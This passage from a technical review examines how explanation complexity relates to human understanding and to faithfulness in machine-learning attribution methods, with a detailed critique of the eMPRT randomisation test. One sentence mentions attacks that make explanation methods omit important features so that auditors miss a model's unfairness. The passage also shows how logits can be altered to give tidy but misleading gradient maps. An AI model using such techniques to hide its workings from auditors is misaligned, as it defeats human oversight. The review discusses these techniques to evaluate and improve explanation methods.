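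*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier study in which people only checked whether an answer fitted an explanation, also found that complexity slowed people down and made them less satisfied. New concepts and additional lines again added more time than repeated terms did.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) goes beyond these findings in saying it is well studied that complexity makes explanations harder for people to use. It proposes training an algorithm to replace the human user in tests of explanations, and warns that the algorithm may do better with complex explanations if the extra detail helps it predict. People would then do badly with a complex explanation because they cannot take it all in, even though it contains more useful information.

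### Which explanations people like

In the study by Lage and colleagues, participants also rated how hard each explanation was to use, on a scale from 1 to 5. More lines, more terms and more new concepts all made explanations seem harder. Going from two lines to ten raised the rating by about 0.4 points. The type of question had a larger effect. Asking whether a change would alter the answer raised the rating by about a point compared with asking for a prediction. Lage and colleagues caution that participants may have preferred quick tasks because finishing sooner raised their rate of pay.

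Psychologists have found that people sometimes prefer simple explanations and sometimes complex ones. Tania Lombrozo reported in 2007 that people prefer explanations that are simple and highly probable. In 2017, Zemla and others asked people to judge everyday explanations from online sources, including a Reddit forum where users ask for simple answers. The raters preferred explanations that named more causes. Both studies concern the causes of events, so a simple explanation is one with few causes. Neither study measured how attribution is spread over features.

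Whether people prefer an explanation may also depend on whether they agree with it. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, recruited 175 people who knew about football and kept the answers of 149. Participants saw the players' positions at the moment of a shot, a model's estimate of the chance of a goal, and scores showing how each feature had raised or lowered that estimate. They rated how much they agreed with the explanation and could mark scores they thought were wrong. They marked an average of 1.8 scores as wrong in explanations with low average ratings, and 0.7 in the rest.

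People in a study by Stradiotti and colleagues seem to have judged explanations partly by whether the scores matched their own understanding of football. An explanation that faithfully described a model's bad reasoning could therefore get low ratings. The researchers treat faithfulness and agreement with users as separate parts of quality. They did not test whether simpler explanations got higher ratings.

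Liking an explanation can also do harm. Lage and colleagues describe a study by Bussone and others of systems that advise doctors. In that study, very detailed explanations increased users' trust but also made them rely on the system too much. Giving short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust.

### Predicting what the model will do

Asking people to predict a model's output is a more demanding test of understanding. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, using a model that estimated New York apartment prices. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants could see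 the coefficients, while others saw only the features and the estimated price.

All participants saw the same apartments, with the same eight facts about each and the same predicted prices. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group worked without a model.

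People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its outputs best. People who saw all eight coefficients of the eight-feature model did worst, even compared with those who saw no coefficients. The researchers had predicted that the simple visible model would do well, but they noticed the poor result for the eight-feature model only when they looked back at the data. Both results recurred in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that a simple explanation helps people understand a model and that a complex one can be worse than no explanation.

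Predicting the model's estimates better did not lead people to make better use of them. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's estimates. Those who saw the simple model with its coefficients did not follow it more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients. In the first experiment, those shown the simple model reported more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment.

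Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether attribution maps taught people to predict an image classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from 723 across three tasks, with about 30 in each group. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps, and went through this cycle three times. One group saw maps of what naturally catches the eye, computed without the classifier, to check whether just having a map made people pay more attention.

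In the first task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts could not tell apart by shape. In the third, it classified two kinds of fox, which it often confused. The table gives each method's usefulness score, which compares participants' accuracy with that of people who trained without maps. A score above 1 means the maps helped.

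| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps computed without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Occlusion measures how much covering part of an image changes the output. GradCAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad had statistically significant benefits for huskies and wolves. By the last session, people who had trained with GradCAM maps correctly predicted 84 per cent of the classifier's answers, against 63 per cent for those who had trained without maps. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had statistically significant benefits for leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

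Colin and colleagues also scored the methods' faithfulness with a deletion test. The scores were only weakly related to usefulness, and the relation may have been negative. A good deletion score is therefore a poor guide to whether a map will help someone. Because deletion tests have the problems described earlier, this result does not show that faithful maps are less useful.

The researchers hid the maps during testing because a map can reveal the answer. If a map merely encoded the classifier's decision, someone could use it to predict the classifier perfectly without learning anything about how it works. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with this problem differently for models that answer questions about a text. A predictor sees the model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to a changed question, first without an explanation of the original answer and then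 with one. The explanation counts as useful if it improves the guess.

### Catching the model's mistakes

People often hope that an explanation will help them notice when a model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this by ending each session of their first experiment with two unusual apartments. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overestimated the price of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants should have set their estimates well below the model's.

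All four groups that had a model gave higher estimates than people who had none. Those who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's mistaken price than those who could not, even though the coefficients showed how heavily the model weighted bathrooms. The second experiment produced the same result. People with the simple two-feature model were no more likely to detect the mistake, although they were best at predicting the model's output.

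The group suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and people who could see the coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The fourth experiment returned to the original design but added a note for some participants that the apartment was unusual. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients largely disappeared.

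This fits the view that too much information can overwhelm people, but it does not show that a sparser explanation solves the problem. People could already learn how the model behaved from two visible coefficients, but a warning about the apartment, or a chance to think about the price beforehand, helped them catch its mistake.

### Do complexity scores predict usefulness?

None of these studies tested contribution entropy, histogram entropy or the Gini index as a predictor of how well people perform. Lage and colleagues varied lines, terms, concepts and repetitions in written rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of features and whether people could see the coefficients. An explanation with two features will usually have a lower contribution entropy than one with eight, but nobody computed the scores, and their experiment did not include maps with thousands of pixels.

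Of these studies, only the one by Colin and colleagues compared a complexity score for attribution maps with people's performance. They wanted to use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an image. Nobody can compute this exactly, so they estimated it by compressing the maps as JPEG images. Unlike entropy and the Gini index, this estimate depends on how the pixels are arranged.

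For huskies and wolves, complexity and usefulness had a strong negative correlation across the methods, and the simplest maps were the most useful. The results for leaves were inconclusive. The foxes gave no evidence either way, because no method helped there. Colin and colleagues describe the link overall as weak but possibly real.

The husky result rests on only six attribution methods, and they differ in more than complexity. GradCAM, the most useful of them, produces coarse maps that highlight broad areas. These suit a task where the classifier relies on the background, because a participant only has to notice that the snow is highlighted. To sort the leaves, people had to look at fine details such as veins and edges. Plain gradient maps were among the most useful methods for leaves, though they had been among the least useful for huskies and wolves. The differences between methods on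 leaves were small, but they suggest that the best level of detail depends on what the classifier uses.

Complexity did not explain why the maps failed on the foxes either, since these maps were about as complex as those in the tasks where maps helped. Colin and colleagues found that the similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes explained the failure better. A map can show that the classifier uses the ears without showing whether it responds to their shape, size or colour. When both kinds of fox have similar ears, a simpler map does not supply this information.

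## The case for testing explanations by their rise in complexity

Researchers also use complexity to check whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned. Hedström and colleagues designed the Efficient Model Parameter Randomisation Test (eMPRT) to do this. They designed it because the original test, which compares a method's maps directly, favours methods with noisy maps.

### Why noisy maps do well in the original test

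In the original test, a method does well if its two maps differ. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random numbers for each map would get an excellent result, because noise differs from almost everything, including other noise.

Binder and colleagues proved this for SSIM, the image similarity index that many versions of the test use. For a patch of one map and the matching patch of the other, the index is

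SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)] × [(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the patches' means, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The covariance σ₁₂ is positive if the two patches tend to be bright in the same places and zero if their patterns are unrelated.

Suppose the means and variances stay fixed and the covariance cannot be negative. The covariance appears only in the second factor, where a larger value raises the result, so the size of the SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. The first factor is never larger than 1, because 2μ₁μ₂ is never larger than μ₁² + μ₂². The smallest possible SSIM is therefore at most

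C₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

which is close to zero unless the patches are nearly flat. Allowing negative covariances changes little, since unrelated noise still gets a very small SSIM.

Adding noise to a method's maps can halve the SSIM and so make the method appear twice as sensitive to the weights. Suppose attributions run from 0 to 1, both patches have the same mean and a variance of 0.04, and C₂ has its usual value of 0.0009. If the patches have a correlation of one half, the SSIM is 0.51. If the method then adds independent noise with a variance of 0.04 to each map, the covariance stays the same but the variances double, and the SSIM falls to 0.25.

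Other ways of comparing maps have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues proved that Spearman rank correlation is also lowest for unrelated maps, again ignoring negative values. They also considered the mean squared difference between normalised maps, where a larger difference gives the method a better score. This difference is largest for unrelated maps, reaching 2 when the average attribution is near zero. In their experiments, the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2.

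A low similarity could mean either that a method's maps are noise or that the method responds strongly to the weights, and the test cannot separate the two causes. Binder and colleagues concluded that similarity scores can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

The test's result can also depend heavily on how the maps are compared. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports the test for KernelSHAP, which here altered superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. After VGG-16, an image classifier, was randomised, the new maps had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the originals, but a correlation of 0.87 when the comparison used the directions of edges. The superpixels come from the picture, not the network, so their outlines appeared in both sets of maps.

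### The order of the layers

Another problem with the original test is that it randomizes the layers from the output down. Until the last step, some lower layers keep their trained weights. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should leave the grass dark in both cases, so the two maps should share some of their structure.

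Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, have a similar effect. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, a network with such connections, and found that the new class scores still correlated with the original ones. The network had changed less than users of the test assume, so a faithful explanation would also have changed little.

Hedström and colleagues therefore tried randomising the layers from the bottom up. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in either order, but the maps changed more in the bottom-up version. This was true even of Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, whose maps had seemed almost unaffected in the top-down version. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly, possibly because SSIM still favoured the noisy ones.

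### Averaging the noise away

Smooth MPRT is the more cautious of the group's two repairs. It keeps the comparison but tries to remove the noise first. It averages a method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, once for the trained network and once for the randomised one, and then compares the two averages.

The group tried it with seven attribution methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. SSIM rose strongly for the gradient methods, so they did worse than before, but it hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺. We would expect this pattern if noise had been helping the gradient methods.

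However, the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Using up to 300 noisy copies instead of 50 made little difference, so the drop probably wasn't small because there were too few copies. The noise that averaging removes seems to explain only a small part of the difference in scores between methods.

Smooth MPRT is also slow. In a network with 16 layers of weights, it needs 850 maps per image, while the original test needs 17 if it randomises one layer at a time. Hedström and colleagues also raise the more basic objection that the noise may be a genuine property of a method. People who use the method will see that noise, so a test that removes it may assess maps that nobody will use.

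### How eMPRT works

eMPRT needs only two maps per image:

1. Compute the map for the trained network and measure its histogram entropy.
2. Replace all the network's weights with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and class, and measure its histogram entropy.
4. Subtract the first entropy from the second and divide by the first.

In symbols,

q = (ξ_after − ξ_before) / ξ_before

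where ξ is the histogram entropy with 100 bins. If randomisation raises it from 3.0 to 3.6, q is 0.20. A positive score means the map became more complex, a negative score means it became simpler, and 0 means that its complexity did not change.

This test avoids several of the earlier difficulties. No layer keeps its trained weights, so the order of the layers does not matter. The test also needs no similarity measure. A method can't score well just by returning unrelated noise each time, because random maps of the same kind have almost the same entropy before and after randomization, so q is about 0. Under SSIM, the same maps would score like those of an ideal method.

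Hedström and colleagues divide by the first entropy to allow for the normal complexity of a method's maps. They argue that this makes scores easier to compare across methods and networks. They also treat the result as a measure of faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, likewise lists the randomisation test under fidelity, citing their paper. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies eMPRT to classifiers of satellite images.

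### From an uncertain output to a complex map

The argument for expecting a rise starts from the entropy of the network's output, which is often low in a trained classifier because the classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class. A randomised classifier has no sound basis for favouring any class and tends to spread the probability more evenly, which raises the entropy. With 1,000 classes, the entropy can reach ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Hedström and colleagues measured the output entropy of their own networks and found that it rose after randomisation.

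They then argue that an explanation of such an output should carry less information, and that the histogram entropy of its map should therefore rise. *Fixing What Is Broken* (2024), an unfinished early draft of their paper, goes further and proposes that the entropy of the explanation is proportional to the entropy of the output. The published paper leaves out the proportionality and says only that one would expect a faithful method to show the rise.

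Neither version derives it. One entropy measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes, and the other measures how varied the pixels' attribution values are. A simple case shows that the first can rise while the second stays the same.

A linear classifier multiplies the pixels by weights to get a score for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing every weight by 1,000 makes all the scores nearly equal, so the output entropy rises almost to its maximum. The gradient of a class score is that class's weights, so every value in the gradient map also shrinks to a thousandth of what it was, but the pattern stays the same. If the histogram's bins stretch from the map's lowest value to its highest, the histogram entropy does not change and q is 0.

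The same is true of a deep ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that many networks add at each layer. Dividing all the weights by the same positive number shrinks the class scores but doesn't change which ReLUs are on, so the gradient map keeps its pattern. This holds even if the weights are random. A researcher could therefore make the output as certain or uncertain as they liked by scaling the random weights, without changing the map's entropy.

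It is also unclear what a map with less information should look like. If a network uses no pixel more than any other, a map with the same value everywhere would show this clearly, and its histogram entropy would be 0. *Fixing What Is Broken* notes that uniform random maps have the highest complexity under this measure and that constant maps count as sparse. Expecting complexity to rise therefore assumes that a method lacking information will produce varied values rather than equal ones.

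Some methods do behave that way. *HattriQ* (2025) describes an attribution method for machine learning models that run on quantum computers. The researchers compared trained models with models whose parameters were drawn from three random distributions. For a handwritten 4, the trained model's map highlighted the angular edge on the digit's left side, while the random models' maps had scores all over the image. This fits the expectation behind eMPRT, but the researchers judged the maps by eye and did not compute their histogram entropy. Experiments are needed to determine whether most randomised networks produce noisier maps.

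### Results for ten attribution methods

Hedström and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on 300 ImageNet photographs. They also tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 1,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The LeNet networks were right 98 per cent of the time on digits and 87 per cent on clothing.

Their ten methods were the signed gradient, the unsigned gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a related method that samples its gradients at random), GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation, LRP-z⁺ and LRP-ε (another form of layer-wise relevance propagation). As a control, the group added maps of uniform random numbers, which did not depend on the network or the picture.

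No method scored highest in every setting. Even after full randomisation, none reached the entropy of the uniform random maps, and none closely followed the rise in the output's entropy. The group concluded that all ten did badly in absolute terms. That conclusion relies on the assumption that a perfect method would reach the entropy of uniform noise, but even pure Gaussian noise does not reach it.

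The rankings differed greatly from those of the original test. Guided Backpropagation, the best-known failure of 2018, ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. This agrees with the pixel-removal tests by Binder and colleagues. The agreement partly supports eMPRT, but it concerns only a few methods, and pixel-removal tests have their own problems.

The best argument for the new test is how it ranks the random maps. They consistently ranked lower under eMPRT than under the original test, as they should, although in some settings LRP-ε, GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them by small margins.

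Every draw of uniform noise has practically the same entropy, so the control's score is about 0. Where the three methods ranked below the control, they scored about 0 or less, which means that their maps on average became no more complex when the network lost everything it had learned. Yet Hedström and colleagues report that all ten methods changed to some degree under randomisation. At least in those settings, then, maps responded to the loss of the weights without becoming more complex.

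### What the reliability scores measure

The group also compared the reliability of eMPRT, Smooth MPRT and the original test. They used MetaQuantus, which tests evaluation measures by disturbing either the images or the network's weights and tracking how the scores change.

A reliable measure should give similar scores and rank the explanation methods in the same order after a minor disturbance, but give clearly different scores and a different order after a severe one. The procedure rates the measure from 0 to 1 on each of these four expectations and averages the ratings, so a perfect measure would get 1.

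Hedström and colleagues did this for four groups of two to five attribution methods on each of their four combinations of network and data, making 16 settings. eMPRT was the most reliable test in nine settings and Smooth MPRT in the other seven. eMPRT was less reliable than the original test in four settings. The table shows averages over the four groups of methods for each network.

| Network and data | eMPRT | Smooth MPRT | Original test |
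|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Most of eMPRT's advantage comes from its results on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the three tests score nearly the same, and the differences between them are smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.04. The group acknowledges that not every difference is statistically significant.

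Even a large advantage would show only that eMPRT gives consistent results. Suppose explanations were scored by the average size of their attributions. A little noise in the picture would hardly affect this score, while severe damage to the network could change it a great deal. The score might therefore do well under MetaQuantus even though it doesn't measure faithfulness.

Testing whether eMPRT measures faithfulness would require explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Yona and Greenfeld's pictures could provide these, because each shows two objects and only one determines the label. One could then check whether methods that highlight that object get higher eMPRT scores than methods that do not. The reliability experiment does not include this comparison.

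### How the starting map limits the score

Histogram entropy with 100 bins cannot exceed 4.61, so a map that is already complex for the trained network cannot become much more complex. The table shows the scores the formula gives for three starting values, depending on what the method returns for the randomised network. For Gaussian noise, it uses the earlier estimate of 3.9.

| Entropy for the trained network | Uniform noise afterwards | Gaussian noise afterwards | Blank map afterwards |
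|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.07 | 1.60 | −1 |
| 3.0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | −1 |
| 4.2 | 0.10 | −0.07 | −1 |

A method that starts at a complexity of 4.2 can score at most 0.10, even if its maps lose all their content, while one that starts at 1.5 can score up to 2.07. Yet the two methods may respond equally well to the weights and return the same noise at the end. With Gaussian noise, the method that starts at 4.2 even gets a negative score.

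Dividing by the first entropy increases this difference, although it was meant to make methods comparable. As the first entropy goes from 1.5 to 4.2, the largest possible rise shrinks from 3.11 to 0.41, a factor of about 8, while the largest possible score shrinks by a factor of about 21. The score therefore favors methods whose maps are simple to begin with. That would be reasonable if simpler maps were more faithful, but that is a separate claim, which the test should not assume.

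Histogram entropy ignores where the pixels are, so eMPRT can also miss a complete change. If a method highlights a bird for the trained network and scatters the same values over the picture for the randomised one, q is 0.

### Blank maps and a disguised edge detector

A method can get the worst possible score by correctly explaining a randomised network. Suppose the randomised network gives the same output for every picture. No pixel affects the output, so a faithful method should return a blank map. The map's histogram entropy is 0, so q is −1, which is the lowest possible score because entropy is never negative.

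This has happened in a real network. *Playing the network backward* randomised every convolutional and linear layer of a ResNet-50 but kept the trained normalisation layers, which rescale activations. The network's output then no longer depended on which superpixels were altered, so LIME and KernelSHAP, which both work by altering superpixels, returned constant maps. A different way of randomising might have had a different result. The paper did not compute eMPRT, but the eMPRT formula gives −1 for both methods, provided the original maps were not constant too. By any ordinary standard, both methods had correctly shown that the network was no longer using the picture.

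The opposite mistake is also possible. A method could draw the picture's outlines with an edge detector and add random noise that gets stronger as the entropy of the network's output rises. The method uses nothing else from the network, so its map contains no information about which pixels the network uses.

Suppose one pixel in ten lies on an outline and has the value 1, and the rest have the value 0. The method adds uniform noise between 0 and 0.05 for the trained network, whose output is fairly certain, and between 0 and 1 for the randomised network. The histogram entropy rises from about 1.9 to 4.2, and q is about 1.2. A method that responded perfectly to the weights but started at an entropy of 3.0 could not score that high.

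Both maps still contain the outlines. A direct comparison would reveal them, because the two maps have a correlation of 0.72. eMPRT reduces each map to a single number before making any comparison. This avoids the original test's bias toward noise, but it also prevents eMPRT from detecting the outlines, which were the reason for the original test.

Nobody would offer this edge detector as a serious explanation method, but an ordinary method could also score highly because its outlines survive randomisation while noise grows. Gradient times input, for example, lets the picture show through even when the weights are random. If the gradient is also more varied with random weights than with trained ones, the entropy can rise while the picture remains visible, and a high score alone would not reveal that the picture is still there.

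### The limits that its authors state

Hedström and colleagues say that no single measure, including eMPRT, can establish how good an explanation is, and they recommend using several. They also warn that eMPRT scores may vary with the task and the data, for instance with the size of the objects in the pictures, and that the number of bins may need adjusting.

The size of the object can strongly affect the score. Suppose a method marks every pixel of an object with 1 and every other pixel with 0. The entropy is 0.69 if the object covers half the picture and 0.10 if it covers 2 per cent. If both maps turn into Gaussian noise after randomisation, the score is about 4.6 for the larger object and 39 for the smaller one. Real attribution maps have many more than two values, so the effect will usually be smaller, but an average over many pictures could still depend strongly on a few with small objects.

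The number of bins can even change which method scores higher. Suppose one method's entropy rises from 2.0 to 3.0 and another's from 3.0 to 4.4. Their scores are 0.50 and 0.47, so the first scores higher. With 1,000 bins instead of 100, and smooth enough histograms, each entropy increases by about 2.3. The rises stay the same but the starting values are larger, so the scores fall to 0.23 and 0.26. The second method now scores higher, although neither method's maps have changed. Using 100 bins throughout makes the group's own results comparable with each other but gives no reason to think that 100 is correct.

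They suggest that future work could combine eMPRT with Smooth MPRT. This would help with some of the cases above, because a similarity measure would detect the edge detector and a method that always returns fresh noise would gain nothing under eMPRT. But a method that drew outlines when the output was certain and pure noise when it was not would pass both tests, even though its explanations would contain no information about which pixels the network uses.

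*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the original randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be no help in practice. eMPRT is stricter because it requires the map to change in one particular direction. The blank maps show that a faithful map need not meet this extra requirement, even if we accept that it must change.

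## The case for treating complexity and quality as separate properties

The blank maps were correct because the randomised network no longer used the picture. The complexity of a correct map depends on the model it describes, so we cannot determine whether a map is correct from a complexity score computed without the model. Two very small models are enough to show this.

### Two models with opposite correct maps

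Suppose two linear models each take 100 features, all equal to 1. One adds all the features and outputs 100, while the other outputs only the first feature, which is 1. For both models, multiplying each weight by its input gives the correct map of how much each feature contributes to the output.

For the summing model, every feature gets an attribution of 1, so its map is uniform. For the one-feature model, the first feature gets 1 and the others get 0. These maps score the same as the constant map and the map with one lit pixel in the earlier table, so contribution entropy is at its maximum for the summing model and 0 for the one-feature model.

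Each map would be false for the other model. Removing the first feature from the summing model lowers the output from 100 to 99, but a map that gave that feature all 100 units would imply a drop to 0. A uniform map of the one-feature model would suggest that the fiftieth feature matters, although removing it changes nothing.

A formula that uses only the pattern of a map gives the map the same score whichever model it describes, so no such formula can rank the two maps correctly for both models. The one-feature map is simpler by contribution entropy and the Gini index, so choosing the simpler map gives the wrong answer for the summing model. The uniform map is simpler by histogram entropy, which leads to the wrong choice for the one-feature model.

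This argument shows that a complexity score isn't guaranteed to identify the better explanation, but the score could still be right on average. If nine out of ten real networks resembled the one-feature model, choosing the sparser map would usually be correct. But someone would have to establish separately that most networks are like that model, and the score wouldn't show which ones were exceptions.

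### Trimming a map

A complexity score can also improve without anyone learning more about the model. The ramp map, with values from 1 to 100, has a Gini index of 0.33. If we keep its ten largest values and set the rest to zero, the index rises to 0.90. Contribution entropy falls from 4.42 to 2.30, and histogram entropy from 4.61 to about 0.54.

Trimming the map to its ten largest values requires no access to the model, and the discarded values can't be recovered from the trimmed map alone. Keeping only the largest value would raise the Gini index to 0.99, so the index is no basis for stopping at ten.

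Whether the trimmed map is a fair summary depends on what it leaves out. Suppose the ramp is the correct map of a linear model with an output of 5,050. Its top ten features contribute 955, or 19 per cent. In a second model, ten features contribute 100 each and the other ninety contribute 0.1 each, so the top ten contribute 99 per cent of the output of 1,009. After trimming to the top ten, both maps have a Gini index of 0.90 and a contribution entropy of 2.30, although the first omits 81 per cent of its model's output and the second omits less than 1 per cent.

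Telling these cases apart requires running the model. Subhash and colleagues describe two tests by DeYoung and others for doing so. The sufficiency test keeps the top features, resets the rest to a baseline and measures how much the output changes. A small change means the list leaves out nothing important. The comprehensiveness test resets the top features and keeps the rest, so a large change means the listed features matter. With a baseline of 0, keeping only the top ten features changes the first model's output from 5,050 to 955 and the other model's from 1,009 to 1,000.

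Trimming can hide evidence even when the remaining features account for most of the attribution. Suppose a loan model adds 10 points for each of ten facts about an applicant and subtracts 1 point for each of ninety others, for a score of 10. The ten favourable facts account for 53 per cent of the total absolute attribution, but a map trimmed to those ten shows only reasons in the applicant's favour, and a reader would expect a score of 100.

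Omissions matter especially to auditors. Many small contributions from features that correlate with ethnicity could together decide an application, even if none made the top ten. Subhash and colleagues cite attacks that make explanation methods leave out important features, which could keep an auditor from noticing that a model is unfair. A short list is a fair summary if it also gives the size and direction of what it omits and the reader's task does not depend on the omitted part.

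### A tidy gradient map for the same classifier

It is also possible to change a network so that its gradient maps become simpler while all its predictions stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derived this from the way classifiers compute probabilities. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁ to f_C into probabilities:

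pᵢ = exp(fᵢ(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_C(x))]

where x is the input and C is the number of classes. Now add the same function g(x) to every logit. It may depend on the input but not on the class. Each exponential becomes exp(fᵢ(x)) × exp(g(x)). The factor exp(g(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the probabilities stay the same for every input.

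The gradient of each logit does change, from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any differentiable function, someone could choose it to make a class's gradient map look like almost anything.

The summing model shows how far this can go. Turn it into a classifier with two classes, A and B, where the logit for A is one hundredth of the sum of the features and the logit for B is always 0. When every feature is 1, the logits are 1 and 0, and the probability of A is 0.73. The gradient map for A is uniform. Then add this function to both logits:

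g(x) = −0.01 × (x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀₀)

The logit for A becomes 0.01x₁, and the logit for B becomes g(x). Their values are 0.01 and −0.99, which still differ by 1, so the probability of A is still 0.73. The probabilities for every other input are also unchanged. But the gradient map for A now has only one nonzero feature, and its contribution entropy has fallen from 4.61 to 0, even though all 100 features still affect the classification equally.

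A deletion test can miss this if the researcher tracks the logit for A, because removing features 2 to 100 has no effect on it and the one-feature map looks perfect. Tracking the probability would show that every feature matters. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend using probabilities or accuracy in such tests, because changes in a logit have the same weakness as its gradient.

One way around the problem is to take the gradient of the loss, −ln pᵢ, which depends only on the probabilities. That gradient is

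−∇fᵢ + p₁∇f₁ + … + p_C∇f_C

Adding g to every logit adds −∇g + (p₁ + … + p_C)∇g to the loss gradient, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the loss gradient gives every feature the same value, about −0.0027, before and after the change.

Loss gradients have another weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can greatly change its slope. For a single feature x, adding ε sin(mx) changes the loss by at most ε but can change the slope by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the slope can change by 10, which is thousands of times its usual size in the example.

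These constructions show what could happen, but ordinary training does not deliberately add such functions. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the gradient maps of trained networks usually have a clear structure. They suggest that a logit partly reflects how typical the image is of its class, so the logit's gradient shows changes that would make the image more typical. To test this, they trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that strengthened or weakened the link between logits and typicality. Weakening the link produced the noisiest maps, and strengthening it produced cleaner ones.

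They then used each network's maps to find the lowest-scoring pixels in each image, replaced those pixels with the image's average pixel value, and measured how well the ordinary network still classified the images. It classified them more accurately when the pixels were chosen using the cleaner maps from the specially trained networks than when they were chosen using its own maps.

This is some evidence that cleaner maps better identify the pixels a classifier doesn't need. But the best maps came from other networks, so they had no information specific to the ordinary network's weights. They may have done well because all the networks relied on the object in the picture and the cleaner maps outlined it better. Srinivas and Fleuret judged the noise by eye and did not compute complexity scores.

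### When simplicity costs faithfulness

In their survey, Subhash and colleagues describe a tension between faithfulness and complexity. A simple linear model can serve as its own explanation, which is both faithful and simple. If the model is too complex to understand, a more faithful explanation has to include more of the model and is therefore harder to follow. In LIME, the penalty on coefficients sets the balance. A larger penalty gives a shorter explanation but allows a larger error.

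This tension does not arise in every case. The simplest map is the correct one for the one-feature model, and removing noise can make a map both simpler and more accurate. If the tension always arose, a low complexity score would be evidence against a map, the opposite of what people usually assume.

The evidence on smoothing is mixed. According to Subhash and colleagues, Bansal and others found that smoothing gradient maps made them less faithful, while Yeh and others proved that smoothing makes an explanation more faithful under some assumptions. Subhash and colleagues also cite studies that found Guided Backpropagation's maps simple but unfaithful, though Yona and Greenfeld's experiments qualify that finding.

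*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) derives bounds on the trade-off for a different kind of explanation, a simpler function that stands in for the whole model. It measures the explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose each of d features lies between 0 and 1, and the model's output changes at a rate of at most L. One can divide the input space into small cubes, with m along each side, and record the output at the centre of each, which takes mᵈ values. Every point in a cube is within √d/(2m) of the centre, so the error is at most L√d/(2m).

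Halving this bound on the error requires 2ᵈ times as many values, or 4 times as many for two features and 1,024 times for ten. Short programs can also describe only a limited number of functions, so some models will differ from every short explanation. But these are worst cases, and the one-feature model has a short, exact description however many features it ignores.

### Explanations that carry no information about the model

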